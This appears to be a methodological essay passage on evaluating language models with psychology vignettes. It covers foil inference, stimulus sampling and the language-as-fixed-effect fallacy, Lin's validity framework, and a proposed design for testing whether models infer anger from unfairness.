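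Besch and Gerstenberg compared three accounts of how a listener works out the foil. The listener might choose what seemed most likely beforehand (prior expectation), what is most similar to what happened (closeness), or what could have happened instead, now that the outcome is known (hindsight expectation). The researchers wrote 15 vignettes, three variations on each of five scenarios. In one, Frank wants cooler air and Sally opens a window, though the air conditioning would work better. Before learning what happened, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may take "Why did Sally open the window?" to mean "Why didn't she turn on the air conditioning?"

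The researchers divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. One group chose what the questioner meant, and each of the others made one of the three judgements. This arrangement prevents people from choosing a foil to fit an expectation they have just reported. Four language models then did all four tasks, answering each question 50 times. The first three rows below show how much of the variation in foil choices each judgement explained, using people's judgements for people and each model's own judgements for that model:

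| | People | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | 33% | 12% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Closeness | 37% | 6% | 4% | 21% | 8% |
| Hindsight expectation | 67% | 37% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Matched people's most common foil | – | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Hindsight expectation clearly did best for people. It also did best for GPT-5.2 and Llama, though less well. Mistral's figure for closeness was only 21% because it tended not to choose the foils it judged closest. With three options per question, guessing would match people on about 5 of the 15 vignettes, and Qwen matched them on about that many.

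A study that reported only Llama's 12 out of 15 could have concluded that it interprets questions as people do. The distributions of answers give a different picture. Besch and Gerstenberg measured the distance with cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives high probability to the answers people chose:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people choosing an option) × ln(model's probability for that option)

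Llama scored 1.65, GPT-5.2 1.75, Mistral 2.10 and Qwen 2.63, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.86. A program that gave each option a probability of one third would score ln 3, or about 1.10, which is better than all four models, though the paper does not make this comparison. The measure heavily penalizes a model for giving the same answer every time. If a model chooses the most common answer in all 50 runs, and 60% of people chose it, the model scores about 1.87. The models therefore represented the spread of opinion badly, but the larger two often chose the most popular foil.

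Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices overlap with human ones but aren't based on the same expectations. The evidence for the overlap is good, but the claim about expectations is less certain. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first, and the expectations a model states may differ from the ones it uses to interpret a question. The vignettes also didn't separate the theories very well, because prior and hindsight expectations correlated at 0.86 in people. More vignettes like the one with the air conditioning, where the two diverge, would make a better test.

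### A thousand runs of one story

Each model gave 750 answers about foils, but they covered only 15 vignettes based on five scenarios. Running the models another thousand times would show more precisely how they interpret these scenarios, such as the one about Sally and her window, but would add no information about how they answer other questions.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the general mistake in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit it when they test a few words or sentences and generalise to all others of the same kind, without allowing for differences between them. As Wolsiefer explains, the results then apply to new people only if researchers use exactly the same stimuli. A little arithmetic shows why repetition doesn't help. Suppose a researcher wants a model's average score on a certain kind of story and runs each of *m* stories *n* times:

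variance of the average = S ÷ m + E ÷ (m × n)

Suppose the variance between stories is 1 and the variance between runs of the same story is 0.25. With one story and 1,000 runs, the variance of the average is 1.00025, so the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is about 1. With 20 stories and one run of each, the standard error is only 0.25. Adding more runs of the same stories reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. A researcher who treated the 1,000 runs as independent participants would calculate a standard error of 0.016, about 60 times too small.

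Psychologists have made this mistake in studies of people. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) discusses studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses. Some found children less credible than adults, others found them more credible, and most used only one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. A study with one child and one adult therefore had a sample size of 1 for questions about age, however many jurors took part.

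A huge number of participants can hide the problem. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticises an experiment that emailed over 250,000 people using only 10 sender names, which suggested that the sender was Black or White. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging studies and found that adding participants caused effects to be overstated more. When stimuli differed moderately, correcting for those differences reduced effects by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases, ignoring one source of variation can produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

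The usual solution is to treat stimuli as a random factor, analysing them as a sample from a larger population, as researchers do with people. Another is to give every participant different stimuli. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary analysis is then correct. This is easy to do with language models, because a researcher can run 1,000 different stories instead of one story 1,000 times. Some repetition is still useful. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single answer to each prompt can make random variation look like an effect of the wording.

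If one psychologist writes 200 stories from the same table of appraisals, treating the stories as a random factor lets the analysis generalise, at best, to other stories she would write from that table. A single story can be enough, though, if it appears in every condition. For example, presenting the same story with and without the experiment's name is a fair test of the name's effect, at least for that story.

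### Lin's two frameworks

Researchers planning a study also have to decide which of these checks it needs. Lin proposes a dual-validity framework for making this decision, which combines two traditions in psychology. In the psychometric tradition, researchers judge what a score means from the test's content, how respondents arrive at their answers, how the answers fit together, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. In the causal tradition, they judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion by checking whether the manipulation caused the result, whether the result generalises, whether the manipulation and outcome represent the intended concepts, and whether the statistics are sound.

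A vignette study usually needs evidence about both what an answer measures and what caused it, because the same answer serves as a measurement and as the outcome of an experiment. Rewording the vignette can show what caused a different answer, but not what the answer measures.

The amount of evidence that Lin requires depends on the claim:

| What the model is for | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
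| A research tool, for example to sort texts or write stories | Accuracy, or checks that the stories have the intended effect on people |
| An object of study with its own patterns of behaviour | Reliable answers that fit together and relate to other measures as expected |
| A simulator of people | A match with a particular population, including the spread and relationships of its answers |
| A model of the human mind | All of this, plus interventions inside the model |

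Lin's workflow turns the framework into six stages: define the claim, develop and validate the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the answers, and report conclusions no broader than the evidence. The order matters because an unreliable test limits every later stage. Even when the outcome is measured perfectly, a test's correlation with it can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 therefore can't correlate above about 0.63 with any outcome.

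Several of the rules exist because it is easy to produce more data from a model. Researchers should decide in advance when to stop collecting data, for example when the 95% confidence interval for an average is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They should refine their prompts on one set of items and test them on another. By contrast, *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes a procedure that lets users try different wordings on GPT-4o-mini until the output matches what they expect. They then repeat the best prompt as many times as the original study had participants. Such agreement shows that some prompt can produce the expected answer, but not that the model would give that answer to an ordinary question.

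The workflow would catch many of the problems in earlier studies, but circular materials could pass several of its checks. Twenty stories like Dana's would probably give the same result on every run and after rewording. The answers would be consistent with each other, and they would correlate with scores on other emotion tests made in the same way. Lin requires researchers to check how a model arrives at its answers, and suggests doing this by making small changes to the prompt. The check needs to include a baseline and a reversal, because the stories would pass a test of consistency alone.

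### Does a model infer anger from unfairness?

Yeo and Jaidka found that some models rated John's anger high whenever the vignette said he thought the outcome was unfair. A stricter test would leave out that sentence and check whether the model can infer the unfairness from the events. The claim is that the model predicts anger from unfairness as human readers do, not that it gets angry.

To create the test items, researchers ask about 300 people, without mentioning fairness or anger, to describe a recent event that did not go as they had hoped. They randomly select 80 suitable events, 40 that resulted from another person's decision and 40 that resulted from chance. An editor who doesn't know the hypothesis removes emotion words and judgements such as "unfair" and "deserved". Each event has two versions that differ in one fact. In an invented example, Dana and the other applicants take a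 planting test, and the panel gives the job to the man with either the highest score or the lowest. In another, a builder loses a contract to the firm with either the lowest price or the highest. "Lowest" makes the first result unfair and the second fair, so a program can't succeed by linking that word to anger. Among the chance events, a random draw might give an allotment to someone who joined the waiting list either last week or ten years ago.

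The 80 pairs make 160 vignettes. Each human participant reads 16 of them and never sees both versions of the same event. One group of 300 writes up to three words for what the main character feels, which provides 30 answers per vignette. A second group of 200 rates how unfair the outcome was. A third group of 200 rates how bad it was and how responsible somebody else was for it. The groups are separate, as in Besch and Gerstenberg's study, to prevent people from making their answers consistent.

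The design includes responsibility as a rival explanation of anger. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* reports that most theories agree that anger involves harm for which another person is responsible, but that the evidence on unfairness is more mixed. Each reader in the first group also sees two events from a set of 20 in which the original writer later called the outcome unfair but reported no anger. A model that follows the theory and a model that predicts people's responses should give different answers on these events.

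*Conditions and scoring.* Each model answers every vignette 30 times in separate conversations, under each of three prompts. The blind prompt only requests up to three words for the character's feelings. The named prompt adds that the study is about unfairness and anger, and the wrongly named one that it is about loss and sadness. That makes 14,400 answers per model, but still only 80 independent events. Two raters sort all the words into anger and other feelings without knowing where they came from. The researchers then fit the same equation to people's answers and to each model's:

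share of anger answers = a + b₁ × unfairness + b₂ × responsibility + b₃ × badness + event + error

The second and third groups of readers provide the ratings, and the analysis treats event as a random factor. A word-similarity program serves as a shallow baseline by scoring how close each vignette is to the word "angry".

*The result that would count against the claim.* Suppose people use anger words in 60% of answers to the unfair versions and 25% of answers to the fair ones, a difference of 35 percentage points. The researchers might state in advance that the claim fails if a model's difference under the blind prompt is less than half of this, or no larger than the baseline can explain. Other patterns would support other conclusions:

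| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Anger rises with unfairness about as much as in people, under all three prompts, and the baseline does much worse | The model uses unfairness to predict anger much as readers do |
| Anger is equally common in fair and unfair versions | The model mostly responds to bad news |
| Anger depends on whether somebody else was responsible | The rival theory describes the model better |
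| The difference appears only under the named prompt | The model follows the name or what it knows about such studies |
| The model also predicts anger for the 20 writers who felt none, where human readers do not | The model agrees with the theory more than with people |
| The baseline does as well as the model | The wording still gives the answer away |
| People show no difference either | The items failed or the theory is wrong, and the model's agreement with the theory is not humanlike |

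Even the first result would not show that the model judges fairness first and derives anger from that judgment. Researchers could get better evidence by having the model rate unfairness in separate conversations, then checking whether it predicts more anger where it gave higher ratings. With an open model, they could also look for an internal representation of unfairness and remove it.

### What the remedies cost

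This test needs about 1,000 people, while a researcher can write 20 stories like Dana's in an afternoon. It also gives up some experimental control, because real events differ in length, seriousness, the people involved and much else. Unfair events may also be more surprising or more public, for example. Changing one fact in each event restores some control, but the researcher then has to choose the fact. Adding further remedies can make the stories unlike anything in people's lives.

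No method removes theory completely. Someone who collects "unpleasant events" has already decided that pleasantness matters, and someone who asks for responsibility ratings already has some idea of what causes anger. Even balancing the items involves choices. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* counts stimulus selection among the choices that let researchers reach false positives, because different subsets of the same pool can support different conclusions. Publishing the whole pool and the selection rule in advance helps more than trying to avoid theory.

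Stimuli built from a theory are sometimes the better choice. Dana's original story is a fair test of whether a model can follow an explicit description of someone's appraisals, and a chatbot that failed it would be a poor choice for a counselling service. Easy items like this can reveal failures, even though passing them means little. They can also show what a theory predicts before researchers pay for participants, as long as nobody counts the predictions as data.

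Experiments often need invented scenarios. Real life rarely provides two events that differ only in who was responsible, so a researcher who wants to isolate responsibility has to write them. Besch and Gerstenberg needed conversations in which prior expectation, closeness and hindsight pointed to different foils, and such conversations were unlikely to occur naturally.

A test based on a theory also doesn't always produce the answer the theory predicts. Readers of Gandhi and colleagues' stories about safety, for example, often chose a different emotion from the one that appraisal theory predicted. Lin describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority tells participants to give another person electric shocks. Models given a highly agreeable personality description disobeyed much earlier than models given no description, many of them before the supposed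 victim showed any distress. The description strongly affected the models' behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what someone who took agreeableness to mean obedience would have predicted.
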